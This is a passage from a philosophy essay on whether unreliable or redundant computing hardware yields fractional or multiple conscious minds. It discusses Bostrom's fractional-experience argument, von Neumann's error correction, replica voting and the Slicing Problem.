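| Only the steps taken | 0.9801 | 1 | 1 |
| Only alternatives one change away | 0.9801 | 1 | 0 |
| All eight combinations equally | 0.9801 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

For the middle row, we change either one cell or the input at one step of the run, which gives nine alternatives. The clockwork machine gets all nine wrong. The stuck machine gets all nine right, because reaching its fault would take two changes at once. In the bottom row, the clockwork machine scores 0.25, the same as guessing among the four states.

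Equal weights seem fair for eight combinations but not for a brain. Even Chalmers's 1,000-part automaton has 10^1000 states. A run of 10^15 steps would visit at most one in 10^985 of them, so what the machine actually did would count for practically nothing. Gidon and colleagues say the size of the change their clamp makes depends on the proportion of states the run uses. By that standard, clamping a human brain would remove almost everything, mostly by ruling out states no brain would ever enter.

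Weighting alternatives by their probability would fix this, but it would make experience depend on the surroundings. Bishop's robot might be in a room where everything is red, or in one full of colours with a red square in front of its camera. Its responses to blue would count for more in the second room, even if the robot were identical in both.

Counting only nearby alternatives avoids both problems. But it requires a measure of how far apart two situations are, which Chalmers's all-or-nothing conditionals do not. Changes to a single gate, a single neuron and a single lamp differ greatly, and a theory of consciousness would have to specify which unit to use. Another rule, suggested by Kanai and Ma's condition, is to ignore alternatives that depend on idle parts. That would deal with Olympia, but we would first have to decide whether silent neurons are idle.

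The noisy cells score 0.9801 in every row, because they are equally reliable in every situation. So if all of a computer's gates err at random and at the same rate whatever their inputs, we can score each gate without settling which alternatives matter. We do have to settle this if some faults are permanent, if errors are more common in some states than in others, or if a monitor is holding the run in place.

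## Bostrom's argument that experience can exist in fractional amounts

Bostrom's central case uses gates that err at random, at the same rate for every input. According to Bostrom, if a run on these gates contains no errors, how much of a migraine it produces depends on why every gate gave the correct output.

### Three ways to get everything right

Suppose first that each gate has a reliable core, which a chance device sometimes disables. Whenever that happens, the gate malfunctions and gives a random output.

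Bostrom judges that the computer implements the target computation in the kind of error-free run in which no gate malfunctions. Following Klein's dispositional account, he reasons that every gate had the right disposition and the run activated it, although the devices could have interfered.

In another kind of run, some gates malfunction but happen to give the right output. A gate that receives two 1s might output 1 only because an internal coin landed heads. The gate was not disposed to respond to its inputs at that moment, so Bostrom concludes that the computer went through the right states by chance and only mimicked an implementation of the target computation.

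The third case has no core and no chance device. Each gate has a single disposition, and that disposition is itself probabilistic. Bostrom gives this AND gate as an example:

| Inputs | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This gate has no core, so when it correctly outputs 1, we can't ask whether its core was working. Its disposition was active, which is a reason to say that the computation was implemented. But the disposition only made the correct output likely, and a long series of correct outputs from such gates is still a coincidence.

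Bostrom then imagines a series of computers with progressively less reliable gates. The first computer's gates are deterministic, the next computer's are very slightly unreliable, and the last computer's are pure randomisers, whose outputs have no connection to their inputs. Each computer happens to run without error, although this would be extremely rare for the randomisers. If each output is a coin toss, 1,000 operations all come out right about once in 10^301 attempts.

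The deterministic computer implements the program, and the randomisers don't. Computers very near the reliable end must implement it too, because real computers run programs even though their parts are not perfectly reliable. The difficult cases are the computers in the middle.

### From reliability to quantity

We can set out Bostrom's reasoning in five steps:

1. In an error-free run on gates that are all unreliable in this way, every fragment of the experience is on a par. The run produces either all of them or none.
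2. If the gates are fully reliable, the run produces the whole experience. If they are pure randomisers, it produces no experience.
3. There is no sharp cut-off, meaning no exact degree of reliability below which the whole experience suddenly disappears.
4. So something about the experience varies smoothly with the reliability of the gates.
5. What varies is not the quality of the experience, since no fragment is missing or altered. So it is the quantity.

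Without the first step, we could treat the faulty computer like a damaged brain. If an engineer turned a third of the gates into randomisers and left the rest perfect, the patient might keep the throbbing and lose the nausea. But if every gate is right 99 times in 100, there seems to be no reason for one symptom to persist rather than the other. Similarly, Bostrom avoids more familiar examples, such as infants, simpler animals and people falling asleep, because the quality of experience certainly changes in those cases. The quantity might change too, but they can't show that it ever changes on its own.

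But equally reliable gates may not guarantee equal fragments. Suppose each update of the throbbing takes 10 gate operations, each update of the patient's worry about it takes 50, and a single error would spoil either. With gates that are 99% reliable, a throbbing update succeeds about 90% of the time and a worry update about 61%. If the quantity of experience depends on the reliability of whole updates, the run contains more throbbing than worry. To keep the fragments equal, Bostrom would have to say that quantity depends on the individual gates, or assume that the fragments rely on similar amounts of machinery.

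Chalmers imagines experience fading as silicon chips replace neurons, so that bright red might turn into a dull pink. In Searle's version, the patient goes blind while helplessly hearing their own voice report that they can see. In Bostrom's case, red stays exactly as red, and only the amount of experience decreases.

### What 0.85 of a mind would be

A fully deterministic computer running the program produces one mind, and pure randomisers produce none. Bostrom suggests that a computer in between might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. The figure is an illustration, and he doesn't derive it from any error rate.

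Having 0.85 of a migraine would feel exactly like having a whole one, which raises the question of how there can be less pain. Bostrom considers a pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 units, and answers that there is less pain in the same sense as when one person has a pain that two people had before. He adds that if we want to speak of subjects as well as experiences, perhaps subjects can also come in fractions.

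This answer relies on Bostrom's thesis that two identical brains have two experiences rather than sharing one. The argument that experience can exist in fractional amounts doesn't need that thesis, because it concerns a single computer.

The comparison is also clearer for whole numbers than for fractions, because we can count two patients but can't count 0.3 of a migraine. Familiar fractions usually have a part missing, as 0.3 of a loaf does, but 0.3 of a migraine has all its parts. A film shown with a weak lamp is a closer comparison, because the whole picture is still on the screen. But the audience can see that the picture is dim, while the patient can't feel any difference.

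Bostrom explains what the number of identical experiences means by its consequences. The number of painful experiences matters ethically. The number of experiences also matters for evidence, because we can test theories by how often they predict that observers will have experiences like ours. If fractions work the same way, they affect what someone should believe about where they are. Suppose a patient knows that one computer is producing a whole copy of their present experience and another is producing 0.3 of a copy. The patient should then assign a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, to being on the second computer. This example shows what believing in fractional experiences would involve, though someone who finds them unintelligible will not find the 23% any clearer.

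### Smooth does not mean proportional

Bostrom says only that the degree of experience would vary smoothly with how deterministic the components are. He gives no formula, and very different rules fit his description. Let *r* be the probability that a gate gives the correct output, and let *s* be its chance-corrected reliability, 2*r* − 1. Under each of the following rules, the amount of experience falls from 1 to 0 without a jump.

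| Amount of experience | With gates right 99% of the time | Reliability needed for 0.85 of a mind |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.98 | 92.5% |
| S-shaped curve, 3*s*² − 2*s*³ | 0.999 | about 87.8% |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.92 | about 97.8% |
| *s* to the power 1,000 | about 2 billionths | about 99.992% |

The faulty computer's error-free run contains practically a whole migraine on the S-shaped curve and practically none on the last rule. Bostrom's argument doesn't favour either, so the claim that the amount of experience falls in proportion to the error rate needs a further argument.

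*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) leaves the same choice open in an example about a global workspace, a system that makes information available to many other parts of a mind. In the example, a workspace of size 1,000 produces no conscious subject, a workspace of size 2,000 produces exactly one, and sizes in between produce fractions of a subject. The fraction might depend on size linearly, logarithmically or along an S-shaped curve, so a workspace of size 1,500 need not produce half a subject.

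### A cut-off nobody could find

Bostrom's third step, that there is no sharp cut-off, has a good deal of intuitive support. If gates with a reliability of 0.973 gave a whole migraine and slightly less reliable ones gave none, it would be hard to see what was special about 0.973. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that even apparently sudden changes in nature, such as water freezing, have intermediate stages when examined closely. They also point out that a defender of sudden jumps has to claim that consciousness appears suddenly in every possible gradual series of changes, not just in some.

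Still, two cut-offs would not be arbitrary. One is perfect reliability, but then no real computer would implement anything. The other is the point where a gate's output stops depending on its inputs at all, which separates some connection from none. With that cut-off, gates that are right 50.01% of the time would produce a whole migraine in an error-free run, and only pure randomisers would produce none. An enormous difference in pain would then depend on a connection almost too weak to detect.

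A defender of a cut-off could also say that it exists but nobody can know where it is. Epistemicists hold this view about vague words in general. They hold that a collection of sand becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, although no one could ever discover that number.

Mogensen (2024) uses a handwriting example in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* to show that a sudden loss of experience could make sense. Someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but it describes the socks as bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might gradually decay while the experience keeps its full content to the end.

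Mogensen made the comparison for brains with silicon parts, but it also suits unreliable gates well, because in an error-free run the states that represent the pain are the same however poor the gates are. It helps explain how experience could be lost suddenly, but it doesn't show that experience comes only in whole amounts. Someone who agrees with Bostrom could compare the fading pencil marks to a falling quantity of experience. The hidden boundary also matters more for pain than for pencil marks, where nobody minds which faint line is the last legible one, because it would determine whether a whole migraine occurs.

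Bostrom says that his view is compatible with epistemicism. There may be a sharp but hidden boundary between systems with no experience and systems with some, yet those with some can still differ in how much they have. He compares this to sticks, which come in any length. Such a boundary would therefore refute his view only if a system that crossed it had the full amount of experience at once.

Mogensen objects in the published version of *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that fractional quantities don't avoid sudden disappearance. If an experience keeps its full quality until its quantity reaches zero, then a vivid experience disappears at the last step. The full quality does disappear then, but the quantity lost may be very small. If an engineer made a computer's gates worse in a billion steps, each of which removed an equal amount of a migraine, the last step would remove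 a billionth of the migraine. That billionth would still feel like a migraine, but Bostrom can say that its disappearance is no greater a change than any of the earlier ones.

### No fact of the matter

Another way to avoid a cut-off is to say that there is no fact about whether computers in the middle of the series produce the experience. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends such cases and distinguishes them from experiences with vague contents. Someone who pictures a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles is definitely having an experience, whereas in a borderline case it is indeterminate whether there is an experience at all.

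Mogensen shows how this could still be gradual. On some theories of vagueness, a statement can be more or less true. As the gates get worse, "this run produces a migraine" could become less and less true without ever switching from true to false. Throughout, the run would definitely produce no other experience, such as a milder headache.

Degrees of truth don't measure amounts of pain. Mogensen points out in a working paper that "someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when only one is. If a faulty run is a borderline case, two such runs don't add up to a whole migraine, just as two separate borderline heaps of sand don't make one definite heap.

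Many philosophers, including Searle, McGinn, Tye and Chalmers, deny that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, finds it hard to understand what such a case would be, because a being that feels even the faintest thing is conscious. But implementation could have borderline cases, because its definition does not say exactly how reliable a system must be. If a system has an experience exactly when it implements the right computation, then whenever it is vague whether the system implements the computation, it is also vague whether it has the experience. A computationalist who rejects borderline experience therefore has to find a sharp boundary for implementation or allow the quantity of experience to vary. This gives some support to Bostrom's view, which lets the quantity change gradually without requiring a state between feeling something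 and feeling nothing.

Bostrom also replies to those who accept indeterminacy. He suggests that we could treat fractional minds as a refinement of our ordinary concept of a mind, which is too imprecise to describe such cases. We could then state definite truths about them.

The concept could be refined in several ways, one for each rule in the table above, and these refinements would assign very different amounts of pain to the same run. If the facts give no reason to prefer one of them, choosing between them looks like adopting a convention. But Bostrom denies that a convention could settle how much pain there is. If he is right, there must be a fact about the amount before anyone refines the concept, which the indeterminacy view denies.

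### The same odds from different gates

Bostrom's three verdicts depend on what goes on inside a gate, and gates with different insides can have exactly the same probabilities of error. The AND gate with the 0.99 table could work in any of these ways:

| Inside the gate | Lucky outputs in an error-free run of 1,000 operations | What Bostrom's reasoning suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A core fails twice in 100 operations, and a fair coin then sets the output | About 10 | Mimicry, unless no core failed |
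| A core always works, but a fault inverts its output once in 100 operations | None | Full implementation |
| No core, only a 0.99 tendency to be right | None that we can distinguish | A fraction |

The inverting gate is not one of Bostrom's examples, and it differs from his chance device, whose output doesn't depend on what the core would have done. But the same reasoning seems to apply. In an error-free run the fault never occurred, so every output came from a working core. With the coin-tossing gates, only about one error-free run in 26,000 would have no core failures.

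Two engineers with the same error statistics and the same log of a perfect run could therefore still disagree about whether there was a whole migraine, a fraction of one or none. They would have to examine the insides of the gates to settle it. A computationalist can accept this, because internal structure may matter to experience. But then no measure based only on the probability of error could give the quantity of experience for every kind of hardware.

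Bostrom's treatment of lucky malfunctions also fits poorly with the claim that there is no sharp cut-off. Suppose that in a run of a trillion operations one core fails, and a coin toss supplies the right output. If the computer then merely mimics the computation, replacing one operation with a coin toss removes a whole migraine. The rest of the argument fits better with the view that one lucky output removes a tiny fragment of the experience, or a tiny amount of it. Bostrom distinguishes runs with some lucky malfunctions from runs with none, but doesn't discuss how many it takes to matter.

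Real electronic noise may not fit either model neatly. Suppose a gate reads any voltage above 0.5 as a 1, and random fluctuations disturb the signal. The input always contributes to the voltage, so the input is never switched off, but the fluctuations also contribute and occasionally push the voltage past 0.5. Bostrom acknowledges that a core with a chance device may not be the best model of every kind of unreliability.

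The case for a fraction is weaker if the fluctuations have deterministic causes. The gate's exact physical condition would then guarantee its output each time, and the 0.99 would describe how often that condition is favourable. In an error-free run, every gate was in a favourable condition, so the run seems more like one in which no core failed than one governed by chance. The clearest example of Bostrom's third case would be a gate whose output was not determined by any further physical detail. Otherwise, anyone defending a fraction has to explain why the 0.99 probability matters to experience when the gate's actual condition made the right output certain.

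### Should a perfect run lose anything?

One could object that unreliability is a property of the computer, not of a particular run, even if a gate's behaviour is truly a matter of chance. If a brand of match lights 99 times in 100, striking a match that lights still causes a whole flame, not 0.99 of one. Similarly, when a gate that is 99% reliable receives two 1s and outputs 1, the inputs may have caused the output just as fully as in a perfect gate.

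This can't be right at the far end of the series, though, because a pure randomiser's inputs don't cause its output, and the inputs' influence falls to nothing gradually. Changing the inputs from 0, 1 to 1, 1 raises the chance of an output of 1 from 0.01 to 0.99 in the 0.99 gate, but only from 0.49 to 0.51 in a gate that is right 51% of the time.

So it matters whether the computation causes the experience or constitutes it, and computationalism is compatible with both. If the steps of the computation cause a migraine the way striking a match causes a flame, a weaker influence could still produce a full migraine. But if the migraine consists of those steps, and each step consists of one state bringing about the next, then weaker steps might well add up to less of a migraine.

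Someone who thinks that only the activity during a run matters can reject Bostrom's second step instead. On that view, even pure randomisers would produce a whole migraine if they happened to go through the right states, so no fractional experience would arise in the series. The view is consistent and needs no cut-off. But it implies that the right sequence of coin tosses would be a mind in pain, and it drops the requirement that one state bring about the next, which Chalmers used to exclude rocks.

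### More conscious, or more consciousness?

A fractional experience might seem less strange if consciousness comes in degrees for independent reasons. Lee separates three questions that people often confuse: whether consciousness is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, whether the degrees are discrete or continuous, and whether the concept is vague. Bostrom is committed to quantities that vary continuously, but the reference to epistemicism leaves open whether the concept is vague.

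In a 2020 commentary, Lee says the key issue is whether we can make sense of larger and smaller quantities of sentience, as we can with light, and recommends avoiding talk of degrees until that is clearer. Lee's later paper, *Degrees of Consciousness*, is more favourable to the idea of degrees. It argues that the best-known objections fail, and that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz also argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others.

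Lee lists several ordinary ways in which experiences vary: intensity, duration, complexity, precision, the number of different experiences an organism can have, and how accessible an experience is to the rest of the mind. Most of these don't distinguish the migraine on the faulty computer from the one on the good computer, since in the error-free run the pain is just as intense, long, complex and precise. Accessibility might differ, because information is accessible only if other parts of the system could use it, and on faulty hardware they might fail to. If consciousness depends on accessibility, the faulty computer could therefore have a lower degree of consciousness, but that would not establish that there was a smaller quantity of the same pain.

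Schwitzgebel and Nelson's view is closer to Bostrom's, which they cite as similar. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a madeleine and a memory. They argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number. In a gradual series from a system with no consciousness to one with a conscious subject, some systems may be indeterminate cases, and others may have a definite intermediate value, such as 0.3589.

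But they defend only the claim that at least one of these two possibilities occurs. They report that the philosophers they talk to accept indeterminacy more readily than fractions, and admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. For unreliable hardware, the fraction might depend on how reliable the parts are, but someone would still have to choose how to measure reliability and how to convert it into a fraction.

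Schwitzgebel and Nelson also describe the intermediate cases very differently from Bostrom. Critics say that we can't imagine half a subject, because however faint we make an experience, it is still an experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand is contradictory, since we would have to imagine a definite thing it is like to be a system when there is no definite thing it is like to be that system. Bostrom can't give that reply, because on his view 0.3 of a migraine definitely feels like a migraine. So even if Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right that there can be 0.3 of a subject, that subject might not have 0.3 of a migraine in Bostrom's sense.

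## Redundancy, error correction and partly separated copies

The gates in Bostrom's argument work alone, and nothing detects their errors. But an engineer with only unreliable parts can use extra ones and compare their results. John von Neumann worked out how reliable this can make a system in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956.

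### Three gates and a vote

Suppose we replace one AND gate with three that receive the same inputs, and add a voter that outputs whichever value at least two of them give. If each gate errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For gates that err 1% of the time, that is about 0.03%.

But the voter is a part too. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the error rate of the whole arrangement is

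ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the voter and the gates each have a 1% error rate, the combined error rate is about 1.03%, so the four parts together are slightly less reliable than a single gate. Von Neumann points out that a machine's output can't be more reliable than the last part that produces it.

Voting still helps in a long computation, because without it errors build up. As with the noisy XOR cells, a stored value that flips by mistake once in 100 cycles is eventually no better than a coin toss. In the most favourable case, where the parts do nothing but vote, parts that err 1% of the time can hold the error rate at about 1.03% however long the chain. Voting can also hold the error rate steady below 50% for any parts that err less than one time in six. For parts that also have to compute something, von Neumann's proof applies only if they err less than 0.73% of the time.

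However, the formula assumes that the three signals reaching a voter go wrong independently, so each must come from its own copy of all the preceding steps. Each extra step therefore triples the size of the machine. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which von Neumann estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of wires

His better method, multiplexing, avoids relying on a single final component. Each wire becomes a bundle of *N* wires. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and 0 if at most 7% are on. Anything in between is a malfunction. One bad gate corrupts only one wire among thousands, so the bundle still represents the same value.

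*N* AND gates replace a single one, each taking one wire from each of the two input bundles. This step increases the share of wrong wires. For example, if both bundles should carry 1 and 5% of the wires in each are wrong, nearly 10% of the output wires will be wrong. A second stage then cleans up the output bundle. In one version, it splits every wire into three, shuffles them all, and passes them in threes through majority gates, which reduces the share of wrong wires from 10% to about 3%. The majority gates sometimes err too, but their errors are scattered across the bundle, and the next clean-up removes most of them.

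The shuffling is essential. Without it, a gate's mistake could keep returning to the same gate, and the machine would go on repeating it.

Von Neumann did the full calculation for NAND gates, which are AND gates with the output reversed. The method works if each gate errs less than about 1.07% of the time. For gates that err 0.5% of the time, his formula gives these results:

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that one bundled operation malfunctions |
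|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | about 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | about 1 in 10^18 |

Each gate in the original design becomes 3*N* gates. This was impractical with the technology of 1952, when a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann thought it less unreasonable for nerve cells. He estimated that a human nervous system built this way would need bundles of about 28,000 to limit serious errors to one every 10,000 years. But he doubted that real brains follow such a rigid plan, and according to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy that the scheme required better neurons than he could expect a brain to have.

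### How bad the parts can be

Later proofs raised von Neumann's limits a good deal. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) collects the main results. Most concern formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. "Reliable" means that the final error rate stays a fixed distance below one half, no matter how long the computation is.

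NAND gates can compute reliably up to an error rate of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) shows that no set of two-input gates does better in a formula, and conjectures that the same holds for circuits in general. Three-input majority gates, combined with suitable gates that do the computing, tolerate any error rate below 1/6, or about 16.7%. With five inputs the limit is about 23%, and it approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

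There are also proven limits on what redundancy can achieve. Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that a gate with error rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information it would otherwise carry about an earlier input. This fraction is the square of the gate's chance-corrected reliability, and is about 96% for a gate with a 1% error rate. If two-input gates err more than about 14.6% of the time, the loss at each gate outweighs any gain from adding more paths, and no circuit of such gates can reliably compute functions of many inputs.

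Quantum computers have a similar threshold theorem. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) states that below a certain error rate, a computation can be any length, with a final error rate as low as one likes. However, Gács (1986) notes that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it, and that reliable computing with unreliable parts requires massive parallelism.

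These thresholds mark the error rates below which engineers can make a computation reliable, and they give no reason to think that experience stops there. So they don't supply the natural boundary that seemed to be missing from Bostrom's series of worse and worse gates. NAND gates can sustain a formula of any length at an error rate of 8.8%, but not at 8.9%. This sharp change appears only for computations of unlimited length. For ten minutes of migraine on a particular machine, reliability falls steeply but smoothly as the error rate rises. The threshold also depends on the kind of gate, and it doesn't help a machine without error correction, which can go wrong at any error rate above zero.

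### At which level to count errors

Suppose the laboratory rebuilds its faulty migraine computer with bundles of 20,000 wires and gates that err 0.5% of the time. The emulation needs 10^15 bundled operations a second. The gates make about 3 × 10^17 errors every second, but the chance that no bundled operation malfunctions in ten minutes is still better than even.

This computer's degree of implementation is defined only for a specified level. Each gate gives the wrong output once in 200 times on average, while each bundled operation goes wrong about once in 10^18.

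If experience depends on the computation, we should count errors at the level where we describe the computation that is enough for the experience. Chalmers's definition of implementation lets many physical states stand for one value. A bundle with 95% of its wires on and a bundle with 99% on both stand for 1, just as 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts may both stand for 1 in an ordinary chip. Like a small variation in voltage, one wire in the wrong state is then not an error in the computation. By this standard, the rebuilt computer implements the patient's mind almost perfectly, and the error rate of its gates is no reason to think there is less pain.

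Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, point out that every operation in an electronic computer moves a large number of electrons, so all computers are already highly redundant. A single electron is far less reliable than the logic gate it helps operate. If errors at the lowest physical level determined the amount of experience, no computer would ever produce the full experience of a migraine, and presumably no brain would either.

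The highest level, by contrast, is too coarse. If we checked only the patient's words, a machine that produced the right complaints by an entirely different process would get a perfect score, although a computationalist may well think it feels nothing. The level has to be fine enough to include whatever organisation the pain depends on. Individual neurons are an obvious candidate, but nobody knows whether they are the right level.

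Unlike the voltage clamp, error correction doesn't rule out alternative activity. A majority vote only compares results the machine has just computed, so if the inputs were different, the gates would compute different results and the vote would correct errors in those.

### Whether copies add experience

Voting requires several parts to do the same work, and if the copies are large enough, each could have its own mind. In Bostrom's terms, Duplication is the thesis that two brains in identical states have two separate streams of experience, and Unification is the thesis that both brains support a single stream.

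Bostrom's main argument is ethical. Under Unification, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggested when Bostrom was writing, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent any pain. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that we can still affect which experiences exist, so he accepts Duplication.

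Schneider and Olum raise another problem for anyone who counts identical minds as one. In their example, 1,000 simulated people are divided into ten groups of 100. People in the same group are identical, and each group has bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. Before the race, everyone should give themselves a one in ten chance of winning. Afterwards, the program makes a tiny, unnoticeable change to each of the 100 winners so that no two are exactly alike. Under Unification, there are now 100 winners and nine losers, so everyone should be about 92% confident of having won.

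Some manufacturers have built computers that carry out every operation twice for reliability. If such a computer ran an emulated mind, it would seem to contain two people. Schneider and Olum ask why this engineering choice should matter to a philosopher, but they still prefer to count duplicates separately. Computers can duplicate operations in different ways, however, and it may matter whether the two sets of results are repeatedly merged or kept separate.

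### The split wire

Bostrom approaches this by turning one computer into two. He imagines a machine made of copper wires that runs a mind together with its simulated surroundings, and follows one of the wires through four steps:

1. Signals pass along the wire in the normal way.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
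4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Treating every wire, memory cell and gate the same way leaves two complete computers running the same program. Duplication implies that there was one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a plane can't have created the second stream, and neither can moving the halves apart, since they were already working independently. So the second stream must have appeared when the insulation went in.

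The sheet stopped no current, because none was crossing between the halves of the wire. It changed only what would have happened in other circumstances. Before the sheet was inserted, a blockage in the top half would have sent the current through the bottom half. Afterwards, the two halves could have computed different things if they had received different inputs. Bostrom notes that Klein's dispositional theory gives the same answer, because the halves have no separate tendencies to conduct or block a signal until the sheet divides them.

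This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that only activity matters to experience. The same currents flow before and after the sheet is added, so on that view the sheet makes no difference to experience. Someone who holds the view must say that the second stream begins at some other moment, or deny that there are ever two streams.

### Two routes from one mind to two

Bostrom then asks what happens while the insulation is only partly in place, and the answer depends on how it is partial.

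One way to separate the copies is to insulate a short stretch of the circuit completely, then lengthen it. At first, each gate has a twin, and the outputs of the pair merge before the next gate. This creates no new experience, because a single gate's operation is far too simple. As the stretches grow, a twin circuit eventually becomes large and long-lasting enough that it would have produced some experience on its own. That fragment of experience then exists twice. The patient might feel the throbbing twice but have only one worry about work. Each duplicate is a whole extra fragment, and only the share of the migraine that is duplicated comes in degrees.

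The other route is to insert a leaky insulator through the entire computer at once and gradually improve it. Bostrom models the insulator as a set of random devices, each letting a signal through with probability *P*. There is one computer when *P* is 1 and two when *P* is 0. If the devices switch only a few times, we can check which parts they separated and for how long, then count fragments as before.

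But suppose the devices switch constantly and *P* is large, and by an enormous coincidence every device blocks signals throughout the run, so the halves stay separate. Bostrom reasons that if an implementation has to be reliable, and reliability is a matter of degree, then so is the duplication. Every fragment of the migraine would be duplicated to the same partial extent, and there might be 1.78 migraines. He proposes no rule for calculating this number, but the simplest, 2 − *P*, would give it when *P* is 0.22.

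It is also unclear which half has the extra 0.78 of a migraine. The halves are exactly alike, so nothing makes one the original and the other the partial copy. Perhaps each has 0.89 of a migraine, in which case imperfect separation has reduced the pain in each half while increasing the total.

The case for counting fractions of a mind seems weaker here than for unreliable gates. A noisy gate takes part in every step, so its tendency to err is a property of an active component. No current flows between identical halves even when it could, so the currents within them are the same for every value of *P*. The leak is nearly as inactive as the slack chains on Maudlin's Olympia. One could therefore consistently accept that unreliable gates implement 0.85 of a mind while denying that an unreliable insulator results in 1.78 minds.

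### Three replicas that vote

Suppose the laboratory protects its emulation from errors by running three replicas, which compare results and all adopt the majority's. How often they vote doesn't change the program, but it may change how many migraines there are.

If the three replicas vote after every gate, Bostrom's test for fragments gives one mind, because each replica works alone for only a single operation, and no single operation is an experience. If they vote once a day, each replica goes through the entire ten minutes without help from the others. Each would have had a migraine if it had been the only one, so the test gives three minds.

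The case is harder to judge if the replicas vote every second. A second of brain activity is probably enough for a stab of pain, so by the same test most of the pain exists three times over, even though the replicas keep pooling their states. If they voted every thousandth of a second, perhaps no experience would fit between votes. Experiences may also differ in how long they take, so as votes became rarer, a brief stab of pain might exist in triplicate while a slow feeling of dread still existed only once.

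When all three replicas agree, a vote gives each one the state it already had. Schneider and Olum discuss a similar computer, which computes each state and then overwrites it with an identical state copied from another machine. They see no clear way to say whether the computing or the copying produces the result. On Bostrom's account, a vote that changes nothing can still connect the replicas, because it would have corrected any replica that had made an error.

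Frequent voting also corrects errors more reliably. If each of three replicas has a 1% chance of going wrong in any second, and they vote every second, at least two will nearly always be correct at each vote. If they vote only once a day, all three will almost certainly have gone wrong by then, probably in different ways, and there will be no correct majority to adopt. The designs that best protect an emulation from errors are therefore also the least likely to create more than one moral patient.

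Multiplexing likewise doesn't turn a bundle of 20,000 wires into 20,000 moral patients. Because the wires are shuffled, none has a continuous partner in the next bundle, and no separate circuit runs through the machine for long enough to support an experience. If human brains did work with the redundancy von Neumann estimated, a person with a headache would still have only one headache. Schneider and Olum mention the possibility that each of us counts as many duplicates, but find it unattractive.

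People who try to count digital minds face the same choice. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) distinguishes counting individuals from counting basic computations. Counting computations avoids having to decide where one individual ends and another begins. But three replicas do three times as many operations as one whether they vote constantly or never, and the bundled computer does 60,000 times as many as its original design. A count of physical operations would treat the redundancy as extra mind. Current chips raise the reverse problem, since they often interweave the computations behind many different chatbot replies. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) asks what interweaving would do to the consciousness of computations that would each have been conscious if run alone.

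### The Slicing Problem

Campero and colleagues list arguments of this kind among the objections to conscious digital machines and trace them to Bostrom. He presented the split wire as a discovery about computation, not as an objection to computationalism, but a 2022 thought experiment, the Slicing Problem, turns it into a challenge to that view.

The computer in this thought experiment uses water in pipes instead of electricity in copper wires. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and drop into an output pipe, while a single stream misses that pipe and goes into a drain. Enough water gates could run any program. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet through every pipe and gate, parallel to the flow, dividing the computer into two that work independently. If someone puts dye in one half, the other stays clear. Pressing the button again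 removes the sheet.

If each running of a program has its own experience, the button doubles the number of minds, and further sheets could double it again. The computer contains no more water than before. If identical computations share one experience, slicing changes nothing at first, but the halves may later come to differ, and then there are three possibilities:

- The slightest difference creates a second mind, so a single drop of water could do it.
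- A second mind appears once the difference passes some threshold, which only moves the sudden jump to a later moment.
- The second mind appears gradually, in which case someone has to explain what a fraction of an experience is, and which half has it.

Sharing also has the ugly moral consequence that if three people are suffering in slightly different ways, someone could reduce three sufferers to one by making their states identical. It might even seem worthwhile to make the mildest case worse to do this.

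Computationalism implies that a small computer can run the same mind as a large one, so a computer with pipes twice as wide as necessary always had room for two minds. The puzzle is compelling largely because people feel that more experience should require more matter, which computationalism does not imply. If there can be fractional numbers of minds, the doubling also need not be sudden. The number could rise smoothly from one to two as a leaky sheet was gradually sealed, although it would still double without any added water.

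Those who posed the problem mention several responses. One can accept that minds can multiply like this, deny that there are separate minds to count (for example, by holding that the universe contains only one conscious being), or say that experience needs something besides computation. They are most hopeful about theories that identify consciousness with the energy and arrangement of a physical field. On these theories, slicing would leave each half with less energy and therefore less consciousness, so the total need not grow.

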